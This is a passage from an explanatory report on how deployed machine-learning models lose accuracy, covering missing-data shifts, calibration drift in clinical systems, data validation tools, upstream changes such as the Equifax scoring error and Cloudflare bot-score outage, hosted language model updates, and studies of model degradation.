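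The hospital then connects its system to pharmacy records, so the field is filled for everyone. The 100 patients who cannot speak now score 0.03, and the system raises no alerts. The decisions are worse even though the data are more complete. If instead the software that records medicines breaks down, the field is empty for everyone, so the same 1,000 patients all score 0.30 and staff receive 1,000 alerts.

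Catoire and colleagues use the term "missingness shift" for a change between development and use in which values are missing and why. They note that developers can cause one by collecting measurements for the training data that will not be available in practice. A model that predicts risk from the recorded values alone, ignoring the fact that others are missing, is unaffected by missingness shift if it estimates that risk correctly. However, it is less accurate than a model that also uses the pattern of missing values while recording habits are stable. In their simulations, methods that used this pattern had lower errors wherever it carried information, but each test used the same pattern in training and testing.

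Estimating the risk without using the pattern of missing values also requires stronger assumptions. *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* (2025) describes the usual three categories. Values are missing completely at random if the chance that a value is missing depends on no data, missing at random if it depends only on observed data, and missing not at random if it depends on unobserved data. Standard methods generally require one of the first two. The brain-injury example can fall into the third, and the recorded data alone cannot show which category applies.

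Simulation studies of clinical models have often left this problem out. *Imputation and Missing Indicators for handling missing data* (2022) assumes that the causes of missing data and the method of handling it stay the same between validation and use. *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* lets the causes change, which is closer to what happens when a model runs for years without an update.

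### Four clinical systems after deployment

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026, PLOS Digital Health) followed four systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Nobody changed the models, their input definitions or their thresholds during that time. System A predicted which inpatients would need intensive care within 24 hours, and system B predicted sepsis. System C supported diagnosis in outpatient clinics, and system D used features from CT and MR scans to predict adverse outcomes within 30 days. Each system produced between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions.

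The study compares the validation data with the first six months of use and with the period after that. It measures discrimination by the AUC and calibration mainly by the calibration slope. The slope is b in a regression that models the log-odds of the outcome as a + b × (log-odds of the score). Perfect calibration means b = 1 and a = 0. A slope below 1 means that the scores are too spread out, differing more between patients than their risks do.

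| System | AUC at validation | AUC, first 6 months | AUC, later | Slope at validation | Slope, first 6 months | Slope, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

In systems A and B, the AUC barely changed in the first six months, while the calibration slope fell clearly below 1. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would have noticed the problem late. Kopanitsa concludes that calibration fails earlier and more consistently than discrimination, but system D fits this less well. It had the largest fall in AUC of the four systems, and its slope in the first six months was statistically compatible with 1.

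Kopanitsa lists threshold-based measures in the study's methods but reports no results for them, so the effect on alerts has to be estimated. For system A in the later period, the intercept a was −0.36. If the slope and intercept come from the same fit, a score of 0.10 corresponded to a risk of about 13% and a score of 0.50 to about 41%, and an operator who wanted alerts at a risk of 10% would have needed a threshold of about 0.07. However, analysts often fit the intercept separately with the slope held at 1. In that case, −0.36 would mean that scores were too high on average, and the right threshold could be above 0.10. Kopanitsa does not state which method the study used.

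Kopanitsa then looked for factors that varied with the calibration slope. Missingness was the share of expected inputs that were unavailable when the model ran, and latency was the delay in data reaching the model. The table gives standardised regression coefficients. A more negative coefficient means a stronger association with a falling slope.

| Indicator | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
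| Missing inputs | −0.42 | −0.38 | −0.24 | −0.21 |
| Data latency | −0.35 | −0.27 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| Change in which inputs were available | −0.22 | −0.34 | −0.19 | −0.37 |
| Change in how common the outcome was | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| Change in patient demographics | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

None of the coefficients for demographics differed significantly from zero, nor did the coefficient for latency in system C. The ranking stayed the same when Kopanitsa left out each system in turn. In those analyses, indicators of data flow explained a further 21 to 28% of the variation in performance, compared with 5 to 7% for indicators of the patient population. The base rate hardly changed in any system (in system A it stayed between 8.7% and 9.1%), so the kind of label shift that the odds correction fixes can explain little of the decline.

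The gaps in systems A and B grew most in recent vital signs, laboratory results still pending when the model ran, and notes that staff had not finished. Whether these inputs are missing could well depend on how ill a patient is or how busy the ward is. This pattern is consistent with missing data having damaged calibration, but does not establish it. Each system supplied at most 24 monthly readings, over which gaps and delays grew while calibration declined. Anything else that changed over those months could produce a similar association, and the time term in the pooled model removes only a steady trend. The study also does not report how the systems filled in missing values, which would determine whether scores rose or fell.

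The alerts may also have made accurate scores look too high by preventing some of the outcomes they predicted, as the extra help for pupils did in the school districts. Kopanitsa acknowledges this feedback but did not model it. The claim that missingness and latency give early warning also calls for caution. The study describes them as changing before or alongside calibration and says that this order held up in its checks, but it gives no coefficients for the delayed effects. Even a signal that changes at the same time as calibration would be useful where outcomes take weeks to arrive, as they did for system C.

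The study has a single author and covers a single organisation. Its systems are anonymised and its data are restricted, which makes it hard for others to check. It excluded systems whose operators retrained the model or changed the threshold, so it describes neglected models better than maintained ones. The study shows that calibration can deteriorate substantially in an unchanged model with little change in the recorded make-up of the patients, but four systems chosen this way cannot show how common such degradation is.

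### Checking data before the model uses them

Engineers try to catch faulty inputs with data validation, a set of automatic tests that run before a model receives the data. In an early account from Google, *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (2019), Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues argued that errors in the inputs can wipe out any gain from better algorithms, and that teams should look after their data as carefully as their algorithms.

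1. **Schema.** A written description lists the expected fields and the type of each. If temperature should be a number, the entry "n/a" fails.
2. **Ranges.** Each value must lie within set limits. If a body temperature in Celsius must be between 30 and 45, a reading of 99 in Fahrenheit fails.
3. **Missing values.** A minimum share of entries must be present, such as 99%. The rule can apply to some rows only, for example by requiring an email address for every completed booking.
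4. **Freshness.** The time stamp must be recent enough. A heart rate from yesterday fails if the model needs one from the past hour.
5. **Training against serving.** The software compares the distribution of each field in the training data with the distribution in the data now reaching the model, and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a limit. This test can catch thermometers that all read half a degree low. A similar test compares today's data with yesterday's.

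These limits are fixed thresholds too, and someone has to choose and maintain them. Tools such as Google's TensorFlow Data Validation and Amazon's Deequ can propose rules from a sample of past data, but *Automated Data Quality Validation in an End-to-End GNN Framework* (2025) notes that experts often still have to adjust such rules. False alarms are also a long-standing complaint. *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) reported a method that averaged 2.1 times the precision of an earlier one in a case study at a large technology company.

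Chen, Phani and Schelter (2026), in *PrismaDV*, show why rules derived only from past data go wrong. In their invented example, a program divides revenue figures by their standard deviation. One night all the figures are the same, so the standard deviation is zero and the program crashes, although each figure is acceptable by itself. The automatic test did not check for this, but it rejected the same data because of a rare customer category that the program could handle. Their system, PrismaDV, uses a language model to read the program that will use the data and write tests for that program's requirements.

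The comparison of the tools used 60 programs and 25 deliberately corrupted batches of data for each, giving 1,500 program-batch pairs. A corruption counted as harmful only if it broke the program or violated one of the program's assumptions.

| Tool | Harmful cases rejected | Harmless cases rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Deequ | 560 of 673 (83%) | 693 of 827 (84%) |
| TensorFlow Data Validation | 456 of 673 (68%) | 475 of 827 (57%) |
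| PrismaDV with GPT-5 | 368 of 673 (55%) | 112 of 827 (14%) |

Deequ's automatic rules rejected harmless and harmful cases at almost the same rate, so a rejection did not help predict whether the program would fail. PrismaDV raised far fewer false alarms but let through 305 harmful cases, against 113 for Deequ. Which tool is better depends on how much harm false alarms and missed cases do, as does the choice of the model's own threshold. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older tools, because every batch contained errors and engineers would normally edit the proposed rules. Language models wrote the test programs, with human review, so results on a company's own code may differ.

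Evidence from live systems is scarce. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources on monitoring in general, including checks on inputs. Of the 78 that presented a method or tool, 45 offered no formal evaluation and only nine evaluated monitoring in live use.

### Faults that pass every check

Some faults go undetected because the checks examine different data from what the model received. Suppose a model runs at noon, when a fifth of the day's laboratory results are still pending, and fills the gaps with the mean. By midnight all the results are in the database, so a nightly check finds no missing values and no difference from training data taken from the same database. To catch the fault, the software has to store the inputs exactly as they were when the model ran, including the gaps. The fault is even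 harder to detect if another program fills in the mean before the data reach the model, because the value has the right type, lies within the range and counts as present. Comparing distributions will reveal the problem only if there are enough such values.

Other faults are too small to breach the limits but affect the cases where they do the most harm. In the running example of 10,000 cases a day, data with 100 gaps still pass a rule that 99% of entries must be present. If urgent patients are scored before their results arrive, those gaps may be concentrated among the 200 events. In the worst case, all 100 belong to events that the system would otherwise have caught, and each gap pushes the score below the threshold. Misses then rise from 40 to 140 and the daily cost from 850 to 1,750, almost as much as the 1,800 cost of raising no alerts at all.

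The reason for the gaps can also change while their number stays the same. In the emergency department, 100 of 1,000 patients had an empty medicines field because they could not speak. Suppose relatives start to answer for them, and in the same month a software fault starts blanking the field for a random tenth of all patients. The missing rate is still 10%. Patients with an empty field now have a risk of 5.7%, the average for all patients, but the model still scores them at 0.30.

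The checks can miss a much larger fault if it leaves each field looking normal. Suppose a laboratory system attaches every result to the wrong patient. All the values are genuine, complete and recent, and each field has the same distribution as before. If x1 and x2 are unrelated, even the distribution of scores stays the same. A rule about combinations of fields might catch some of the errors, such as a pregnancy test result on a man's record. To find the rest, someone would have to compare the results with an independent record of the same patients, or wait for the outcomes and find that the scores no longer predict them.

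## Changes in upstream data, code and models

A score can also change when the records are accurate and nobody has changed the model. Other people usually maintain the software that turns a record into a score. One program queries a database, another turns the results into the model's inputs (its features), and a server runs the model. A feature may itself come from a second model, such as an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers, or a language model that another company hosts. The maintainers change each of these components for reasons such as security or speed, while the threshold stays the same.

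### How a small change spreads

Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, interviewed 18 engineers who maintain live models. They give the example of a feature whose default value changes from 0 to −1, perhaps because someone wanted to distinguish missing values from true zeros. In the two-input hospital model from the previous section, the score has log-odds of −3 + x1 + x2. For a patient with x1 = 1 and no value for x2, a default of 0 gives a score of 0.12, which triggers an alert, but a default of −1 gives 0.05, which does not.

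A machine-learning model mixes its inputs, so the importance of each one depends on the others. Sculley and colleagues call this entanglement and sum it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Suppose a fraud model uses one risk rating for the customer's device and another for the internet address, and gives them equal weight because they measure much the same thing. The supplier of the device rating then improves it, and at the next retraining most of the weight moves to that rating. The address rating now has little effect on the score, although it is as accurate as before. If the device feed later fails, the scores will be further off than if it had failed before the improvement.

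The principle is a useful warning against assuming that a change is local, but taken literally it is an exaggeration. A new default for a missing value affects only the cases that lack that value, and only some of those will cross the threshold.

Features that contribute almost nothing to a model can still cause problems. Sculley and colleagues describe a company that changes its product numbers and keeps both the old and new ones in the model to ease the transition. A year later, someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, but the model still relies on them for some products. Sculley and colleagues recommend regularly testing the model without each feature in turn and removing those that make no difference. They also point out that few tools can list the data a system depends on, as compilers can for code.

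### Undeclared consumers

A team that writes its model's scores to a shared log may not know about every system that uses them. Sculley and colleagues call the unknown systems "undeclared consumers".

Suppose the fraud team in the running example logs its scores, and the customer service department starts sending a warning letter whenever a score reaches 0.10. The fraud team then retrains the model on equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate payments, a common way to help a model learn a rare event, and raises its own threshold to match. This changes the base rate in the training data from 2% to 50%, which multiplies the odds of every score by 49. A payment with a true risk of 1% now scores 0.33. Customer service's threshold of 0.10 now corresponds to a risk of about 0.2%, so the department sends letters to many customers who are at very little risk. The fraud team adjusted its own system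 correctly, but it couldn't warn customer service because it didn't know the department was using the scores.

Sculley and colleagues suggest restricting access to a model's output, or requiring a formal service agreement, so that anyone who wants the scores has to ask for them. Otherwise, they say, engineers under deadline pressure will use whatever signal is most convenient.

### Why an improvement upstream can make decisions worse

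Making an upstream model more accurate can invalidate a downstream threshold, because the downstream model has learned to compensate for the old errors. Sculley and colleagues consider an input that was miscalibrated until a silent update corrected it.

For example, suppose an outside supplier's risk ratings for payments are always half of what they should be. The local model has learned to double them, so its own scores are correct. When the supplier fixes the fault, the local model still doubles the ratings, so a payment with a true risk of 5% now scores 0.10 and triggers an alert.

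If 400 payments a day have risks between 5% and 10%, averaging 7%, the daily alerts rise from 650 to 1,050. The system now catches 188 of the 200 frauds instead of 160, but it also raises 372 more false alerts, and the daily cost rises from 850 to 970. The AUC doesn't change, because doubling every rating preserves their order.

Removing noise from an input can make a model miss high-risk patients. If half of the variation in a measurement is random error, a linear model learns to give it half the weight it would give an exact measurement. When a better sensor removes the error, the weight stays the same. The model then underestimates the risk of patients with high readings, and some of them no longer reach the threshold.

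Teams sometimes knowingly build this problem into a system to save time, by training a second model to correct an existing model's output for a slightly different task. Others may then add a third model that corrects the second. Sculley and colleagues call this a correction cascade and warn that it can end in a deadlock, in which improving any single model makes the whole system worse.

### Equifax and the fixed date

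Equifax, one of the three major US credit bureaus, sells credit scores to lenders. A high score means a low risk, so a lender approves applicants at or above its cut-off. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2025), Equifax changed the code on one of its scoring servers on 17 March 2022. Some features depend on dates, such as whether a consumer has ever been 60 days late on a credit card. After the change, the server calculated some of these features from a fixed date instead of the current one, and scoring models such as FICO's used the incorrect values. The Bureau found that Equifax had put "test code" into live use.

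The order doesn't give the fixed date, but suppose it was a year in the past and a model deducts points for any late payment in the previous 24 months. A payment missed 30 months ago would seem only 18 months old, and the consumer would lose points for it again.

The error lasted until 8 April. According to Equifax's own analysis, more than 600,000 consumers received scores that were at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low. The effect on each consumer depended on the lender's cut-off. If the cut-off was 660, a 10-point fall would lead the lender to refuse an applicant whose correct score was 665, but an applicant whose correct score was 720 would still be approved. The Bureau concluded that thousands of consumers may have received worse credit terms.

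Lenders could not easily have noticed the error, because somewhat lower scores over three weeks would have looked like somewhat riskier applicants. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Equifax Pays Penalty to Resolve Allegations that it Provided Inaccurate Consumer Reports* says that Equifax discovered the error in March 2022 but notified the affected lenders and insurers only that summer. Equifax then offered to reimburse those that gave customers the rates they should have had, and dozens did so.

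Equifax accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings. In August 2026, it agreed to pay $100 million to settle a class action on behalf of about 4 million people, as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta's Equifax to pay $100M after miscalculating credit scores* (2026) reported. The company denies breaking the law and says the fault did not affect any information in consumers' credit reports. It has also argued that most scores did not change substantially and that fewer than 300,000 consumers had a change of 25 points or more, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Equifax agrees to $100 million settlement over credit score errors* (2026).

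A federal judge gave the settlement preliminary approval on 17 August. FOX 5 DC's *Deadline nears to claim payment from Equifax's $100M credit score settlement* (2026) reported that by the end of November the deadline for opting out had passed, but consumers could still file claims until 28 December. The final approval hearing is scheduled for 22 January 2027. No court has decided which side was right, and the settlement doesn't establish how many loan decisions the error changed.

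### Cloudflare and the score of zero

Cloudflare carries and protects traffic for many websites. One of its services uses a machine-learning model to give each request a bot score from 1 to 99, where a low score means the request probably came from a program rather than a person. Cloudflare's documentation page *Bot scores* classes scores of 2 to 29 as "likely automated". Customers can block requests with low scores.

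On 18 November 2025, a database change disrupted this system in two ways. According to Cloudflare's post that evening (Cloudflare, 2025), the model reads a file of features that a database query rebuilds every five minutes. The query selects the columns of a table without specifying which database holds it. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the access permissions to improve security, and the query began to return columns from a second, underlying database as well. The list of features more than doubled in length and exceeded the software's limit of 200, although the model normally uses about 60.

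Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of its traffic software to a new one. The new version crashed when it read the oversized file, and visitors to the affected websites saw error pages. The old version kept running but could not calculate bot scores properly, so it gave all traffic a score of zero. A customer's rule that blocked all scores below 30 would therefore have blocked every visitor. Cloudflare said customers with such rules would have seen large numbers of false positives, but gave no count.

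Customers first saw errors at 11:28 according to the post's timeline, or 11:20 according to its opening paragraph, and an automated test detected the problem at 11:31. The cause was hard to find at first because the permission change was reaching the database in stages, so the system produced good and bad files in turn and kept recovering and failing again. The team suspected an attack. It stopped the bad files at 14:24, had a correct one in place worldwide by 14:30, and restored all services at 17:06.

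The crashes made the fault obvious. If all customers had still been on the old version, nobody would have seen an error page from Cloudflare's own software, and the first sign of trouble might have been complaints from blocked visitors.

According to the documentation, a score of zero means that the system did not evaluate the request. A rule that blocks every score below 30 therefore blocks unscored requests as if they were the most likely bots. Blocking only scores from 1 to 29 avoids this mistake, but the customer still has to decide what to do with unscored requests. Under the cost rule, that decision should depend on the base rate. In the running example, an unscored case has a 2% chance of being an event, which is below the threshold of 0.10, so the system should let it through. A website under attack, where most requests come from bots, might reasonably block unscored requests.

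### A new hospital record system

A software change can disrupt nearly every input to a model at once, as an older case from medicine shows. In 2008, the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston replaced the record system in its intensive care units. The new system used different codes for the same measurements. The code for heart rate, for example, changed from 211 to 220045. A model trained on the old codes would find no heart rate in a new patient's record, although the nurses were still measuring it.

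In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) tested how this affects predictions, using 21,877 stays from 2001 to 2012. Their models used data from the first 24 hours of a stay to predict whether the patient would die in intensive care. For each year from 2003, they trained the models on all earlier years and tested them on that year. They then repeated the test after experts had grouped the 181 original measurements into 68 clinical concepts, so that both heart-rate codes counted as one feature.

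| Model | Largest fall in AUC, original codes | Largest fall in AUC, grouped codes |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (neural network) | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (neural network) | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Each fall is measured from the first test year. Retraining every year did not prevent the damage, because just after the changeover nearly all the training data still used the old codes. Most models were slow to recover even in later years. Grouping helped all four, but it took manual work by people who knew both systems, and automatic grouping did less well.

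The study also shows why developers might not expect such a failure. Public versions of these records hide the true dates, so researchers usually mix all years before dividing the data into training and test sets. The random forest had an AUC of 0.82 on the original codes when tested this way, but averaged 0.76 when trained on earlier years and tested on later ones. The study reports no results at a fixed threshold, but a fall of 0.29 in AUC means that the model ranks cases much less accurately, and changing the threshold cannot correct this.

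### Hosted language models

Many companies send text to a language model on another company's servers and act on the reply. A bank, for instance, might ask whether a customer's message describes a fraud and raise an alert if the model gives "yes" a probability of at least 0.10. The provider can change the model at any time. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists safety updates, lower costs and new infrastructure among the reasons, and notes that providers often don't announce the changes. A provider can cut costs by storing the model's weights as less precise numbers, which can slightly change the probability of every answer.

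*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), an early and much-discussed study of such changes, put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One task was to classify 1,000 numbers as prime or composite, with 500 of each. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The prompt asked the models to reason step by step. GPT-4 did so in March, but in June it usually gave only an answer, and the average length of its replies fell from 638 characters to 4. The June version also called about 99% of the numbers composite, which gives an accuracy of about 50% because half of them were.

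Many readers took the first version of the paper as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. In AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that a model's behaviour can change while its capabilities stay the same. The paper's first version had tested only primes, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime and the June version called almost all composite. They concluded that both models were guessing.

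Chen and colleagues then added composite numbers to their test, which produced the figures above. A model that always gave the same answer would score 50% on this test, so the March version, at 84.0%, was not simply answering "prime" every time. The choice of numbers probably explains much of the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30, which excluded about 95% of the composites in the range. Chen and colleagues drew from all composites, including easy cases such as even numbers and multiples of 5, which the March version could recognise even if it perhaps could not recognise harder ones. Neither test shows that the June version had lost this ability, since it rarely attempted to work through the steps.

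The distinction matters less to a company whose software depends on the replies. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a change in behaviour can break a product just as a loss of capability can. On programming tasks, the newer GPT-4 added explanatory text around its code. A person might have found this helpful, but a program that tried to run the whole reply would have failed. In a remark he reposted on his blog, the developer Simon Willison complained at the time about the lack of release notes and asked how anyone could build dependable software on a platform that changed in undocumented ways (Willison (2023)).

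Later evidence suggests these changes are still a practical concern. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* cites three incidents in 2025 in which Grok, the chatbot on X, ran with altered standing instructions because of rogue employees or faulty updates. Changing the instructions can alter a chatbot's answers even if the underlying model stays the same.

Researchers have also developed ways for customers to detect such changes from outside. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next word or word fragment and then picks one, so its probabilities can shift while its visible answer stays the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) compares these probabilities over time and can detect a change as small as a single step of further training. However, the probabilities were available for only 23% of the services accessible through OpenRouter, a gateway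 to many providers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* presents a method that doesn't need the probabilities and costs about a thirtieth as much as the alternatives, and tests it on 131 services from 34 providers. Both methods can show that a model has changed, but a bank would still have to run its own messages through the new version to learn whether its threshold of 0.10 still works.

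### A similarity threshold after a change of embedding model

An embedding model represents each text as a vector, a list of perhaps 1,000 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Suppose a help desk compares each new request with earlier ones and closes it as a duplicate if the similarity is at least 0.85. The company then switches to a new embedding model. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the new model differs from the old one in only one respect. It adds the same component to every vector, and this component makes up 60% of the vector's squared length. If two texts had a similarity of c under the old model, their new similarity is

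0.6 + 0.4 × c.

Two unrelated texts with an old similarity of 0.20 now have one of 0.68. A pair reaches the threshold of 0.85 if its old similarity was at least 0.625, since 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.625 = 0.85. Here is what happens to 1,000 pairs of requests:

| Old similarity | Duplicates | Not duplicates | Closed before | Closed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 or more | 50 | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.625 to 0.85 | 10 | 180 | No | Yes |
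| Below 0.625 | 0 | 750 | No | No |

The number of requests closed by mistake rises from 10 to 190. The new model puts the pairs in exactly the same order as the old one, so it is no worse, and a threshold of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.94 would restore every earlier decision. The help desk could find this value without knowing the formula or labelling any pairs, by choosing the threshold that closes 6% of requests, as the old threshold did with the old model.

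A real replacement also changes the order of the pairs, usually improving it on average. Closing the same 6% would then close a different set of requests, and the best percentage may also change. The help desk would need people to judge a sample of pairs, especially those near the likely threshold.

A worse error is to compare a vector from the old model with one from the new model. This can happen if the company uses the new model for incoming requests but keeps the stored vectors of earlier requests. If both models produce 1,000 numbers, the software will calculate a similarity without raising an error, but the numbers mean different things in each model. For unrelated directions in 1,000 dimensions, the similarity is close to zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.03. Hardly any pair would reach 0.85, so the help desk would stop finding duplicates. To avoid this, the company has to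 run all the stored texts through the new model before it switches.

### Contracts, trial runs and staged releases

A data contract can prevent such failures. It is a written agreement between the people who supply data and those who use it, setting out what each field means, its units, how fresh it must be, and how much notice the supplier will give before changing it. Automatic data validation can enforce parts of the contract. A rule that each feature appears only once would have rejected Cloudflare's file. A contract at Equifax could have required the server to calculate every date-based feature as of the day of the request.

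A contract covers only what people thought to write down, and few would think to specify that "today" means the current date. It also doesn't protect undeclared consumers, because they are not parties to it.

A shadow run tests a new version before it affects anyone. The system scores each live case with both versions but acts only on the old one's score. The operator should then compare decisions as well as averages. Suppose a new version of the model in the running example gives these results for one day:

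| | New version alerts | New version does not |
|---|---|---|
| Old version alerts | 370 | 280 |
| Old version does not | 300 | 9,050 |

The number of alerts hardly changes, from 650 to 670, but 580 cases get a different decision. Only these cases can make the two versions differ in cost, so the operator can leave the other 9,420 out of the comparison. Staff investigate the 280 dropped alerts anyway, because the old version is still in charge, but someone has to check the 300 new ones separately. Suppose the dropped alerts include 56 events and the new ones include 30. Dropping the first group saves 224 false alerts but adds 56 misses, which raises the daily cost by 280. Adding the second group doesn't change the cost, because 270 more false alerts cost as much as 30 fewer misses save. The new version would therefore raise the daily cost from 850 to 1,130 at this threshold.

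A shadow run can still miss faults that appear later. If Equifax had compared the old and new code only on the date fixed in the new code, their outputs would have matched, and the error would have appeared only on later days. Testing with several artificial dates would have been safer.

Many of the engineers whom Shankar and colleagues interviewed release changes to a gradually growing share of users. Operators can then see how people respond to the new decisions, which they can't do in a shadow run, but any errors affect the first users. If something goes wrong, the operator can return to the previous version, as long as the old model, its features and its threshold are still available together.

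### What version pinning cannot prevent

Version pinning means using one named version of a dependency until the operator has tested a newer one. Sculley and colleagues give the example of a table that assigns words to topics. A team can freeze a copy of the table and switch to an updated one only after checking it. Pinning would have protected the help desk from a sudden change of embedding model and the local fraud model from its supplier's correction.

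Pinning requires teams to maintain several versions at once, and a frozen copy goes out of date. If fraudsters start using a new slang term, last year's table won't assign it to the right topic. Pinning also keeps only the software the same, so the base rate, the cases and the costs can still change. A pinned model keeps any faults it had, including security faults that the provider has since repaired.

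With a hosted model, the customer depends on the provider to keep the named version unchanged. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* notes that most providers offer pinned versions, which customers take as a sign that the model will stay the same. But providers may still change the software or hardware that runs it, or modify the model to block a newly discovered way around its safety rules. These changes can shift the scores without changing the version name. A customer can detect such a change by regularly submitting a fixed set of test messages, but only after it has happened.

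The provider may also withdraw the version. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote about GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI kept old versions available for only a few months and then required developers to switch to newer ones. The provider therefore limits how long a threshold set for a pinned version can be used. Before the version is withdrawn, the customer has to collect labelled cases, run them through the replacement and find a new threshold.

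## How often and how fast deployed models degrade

A model's performance can fall even if an operator freezes the model and everything it depends on. Model degradation is a measured fall in the performance of an unchanged model over time, whatever the cause, whether new customers or a worn-out sensor. Whether a model has degraded depends on the performance measure. When the base rate in the running example fell from 2% to 0.5%, the share of alerts that were correct dropped from 25% to 7%, while the AUC stayed the same.

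The starting value also affects how much a model appears to degrade. Suppose a team compares 20 equally good models on a small test set and deploys the one with the highest AUC. Chance probably raised that model's score, so its AUC will tend to be lower at the next measurement, even if nothing has changed.

### Replaying the past and following a live system

One way to measure degradation is a replay, in which researchers train a model on old records, freeze it and test it on records from later years. They already know the outcomes and can repeat the test from many starting dates. But an archive usually includes results that arrived too late for a live model to use, so a replay tends to miss faults in how data reaches a live model. It also can't show how people would have reacted to the model's scores, because nobody saw them at the time.

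Another way to measure degradation is to follow a system in use, as Kopanitsa did with four clinical systems. This captures late data, software faults and the reactions of staff, but it mixes the model's decline with the effects of using it. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department*, a plan for updating a model called T-MACS, notes that deploying a model changes the mix of patients and the relation between inputs and outcomes.

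In the running example, suppose staff prevent half of the 160 events the system catches each day. The records then contain 80 events among the 650 alerts and 40 among the other cases. The measured sensitivity falls from 80% to 67%, and the share of correct alerts from 25% to 12%, even though the model predicts as well as before. Such studies may also leave out systems whose operators retrained them, as Kopanitsa did.

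### Where the figure of 91% comes from

The often-quoted figure that 91% of machine-learning models degrade over time comes from a replay of 32 datasets in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022). The datasets covered flight delays at 15 US airports, the next day's closing price of 11 stocks, delays at four outpatient facilities of one hospital, and the next day's temperature and humidity in Basel. Vela, Sharp and colleagues combined each dataset with four types of model: ridge regression (a linear model), a random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network. This gave 128 dataset-model pairs.

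Their test consists of 20,000 simulated deployments. Each one picks a random launch date t0, trains the model on the year before it, and tests the model dT days later. The result is the relative error

E_rel = MSE(t0 + dT) / MSE(t0),

where MSE is the mean squared error of the predictions. A value of 2 means that the squared error has doubled, so the typical error has grown by about 41%. If the model explained 80% of the variation in the outcome at launch, it would now explain 60%, provided that the outcome varies as much as before. Plotting these values against the model's age shows how the median and the better and worse results develop.

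Some models lost accuracy slowly or hardly at all, while others worked well for a long time and then failed abruptly. In some cases the median error stayed low but the gap between good and bad results widened, so an operator who watched only the median would have missed the growing risk. Errors also rose and fell over a 365-day cycle in airport and hospital data with no visible seasonal pattern. A neural network trained on three months of weather data had higher error peaks than one trained on a full year. Vela and colleagues also saw errors gather around a few values and compared these clusters to the "strange attractors" of chaos theory, although clusters in a scatter plot alone do not establish chaotic behaviour.

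They report degradation in 91% of the 128 pairs but don't say how much worse a model had to get to be counted. Elsewhere they treat a model as accurate until its squared error doubles, but they don't say whether they used this limit for the 91% figure. That figure may therefore include models whose errors grew only a little.

The pairs are also far from independent. Airports and stocks supply 26 of the 32 datasets, and a winter storm or a market crash can affect many of them at once. The researchers kept only pairs in which the model explained roughly 70 to 90% of the variation at launch. All the models predicted a quantity, such as minutes of delay, rather than making a yes-or-no decision at a threshold, so it is unclear how many decisions the extra error would have changed. Above all, none of the 128 pairs was a deployed system, so although the study shows that common types of model often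 get worse without retraining, the 91% does not estimate how many systems in use are degrading.

### Can a model degrade without drift?

Vela and colleagues also make the stronger claim that degradation is a separate phenomenon, which changes in the data can trigger but not entirely explain, and they report it in data with minimal drift. Taken literally, this can't be right for a frozen model, because its expected error is an average over the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes. If that distribution stays the same, the expected error does too, and any difference in measured error comes from chance in the samples.

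The researchers had excluded datasets with abrupt changes in the outcome, but the remaining datasets could still contain slow trends, seasonal patterns and changes in the relation between inputs and outcome. Suppose a stock climbs steadily from $100 to $150 in a year. A random forest predicts by averaging outcomes from its training data, so one trained on prices up to $100 can't predict more than that, and by the end of the year its prediction is at least $50 too low. A linear model that adds a little to yesterday's price would follow the rise. The forest would be receiving inputs unlike any in its training data, even though nothing on the price chart would look alarming. The study doesn't establish how many of its cases arose in this way.

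Vela and colleagues argue that random launch dates reduce the influence of drift. Random dates do prevent a single unusual month from dominating the results. But if a stock rises by a similar percentage every year, its price will be higher a year after a model's launch, whatever the launch date.

Their evidence supports the weaker claim that visible drift is a poor predictor of lost accuracy. On one dataset, a neural network was accurate for a year and then began to fail, while ridge regression stayed accurate throughout. One model for the hospital data kept its accuracy for several years despite outliers and a downward trend. The same change in the data can therefore make one model inaccurate without affecting another, so retraining whenever the inputs drift would sometimes be unnecessary.

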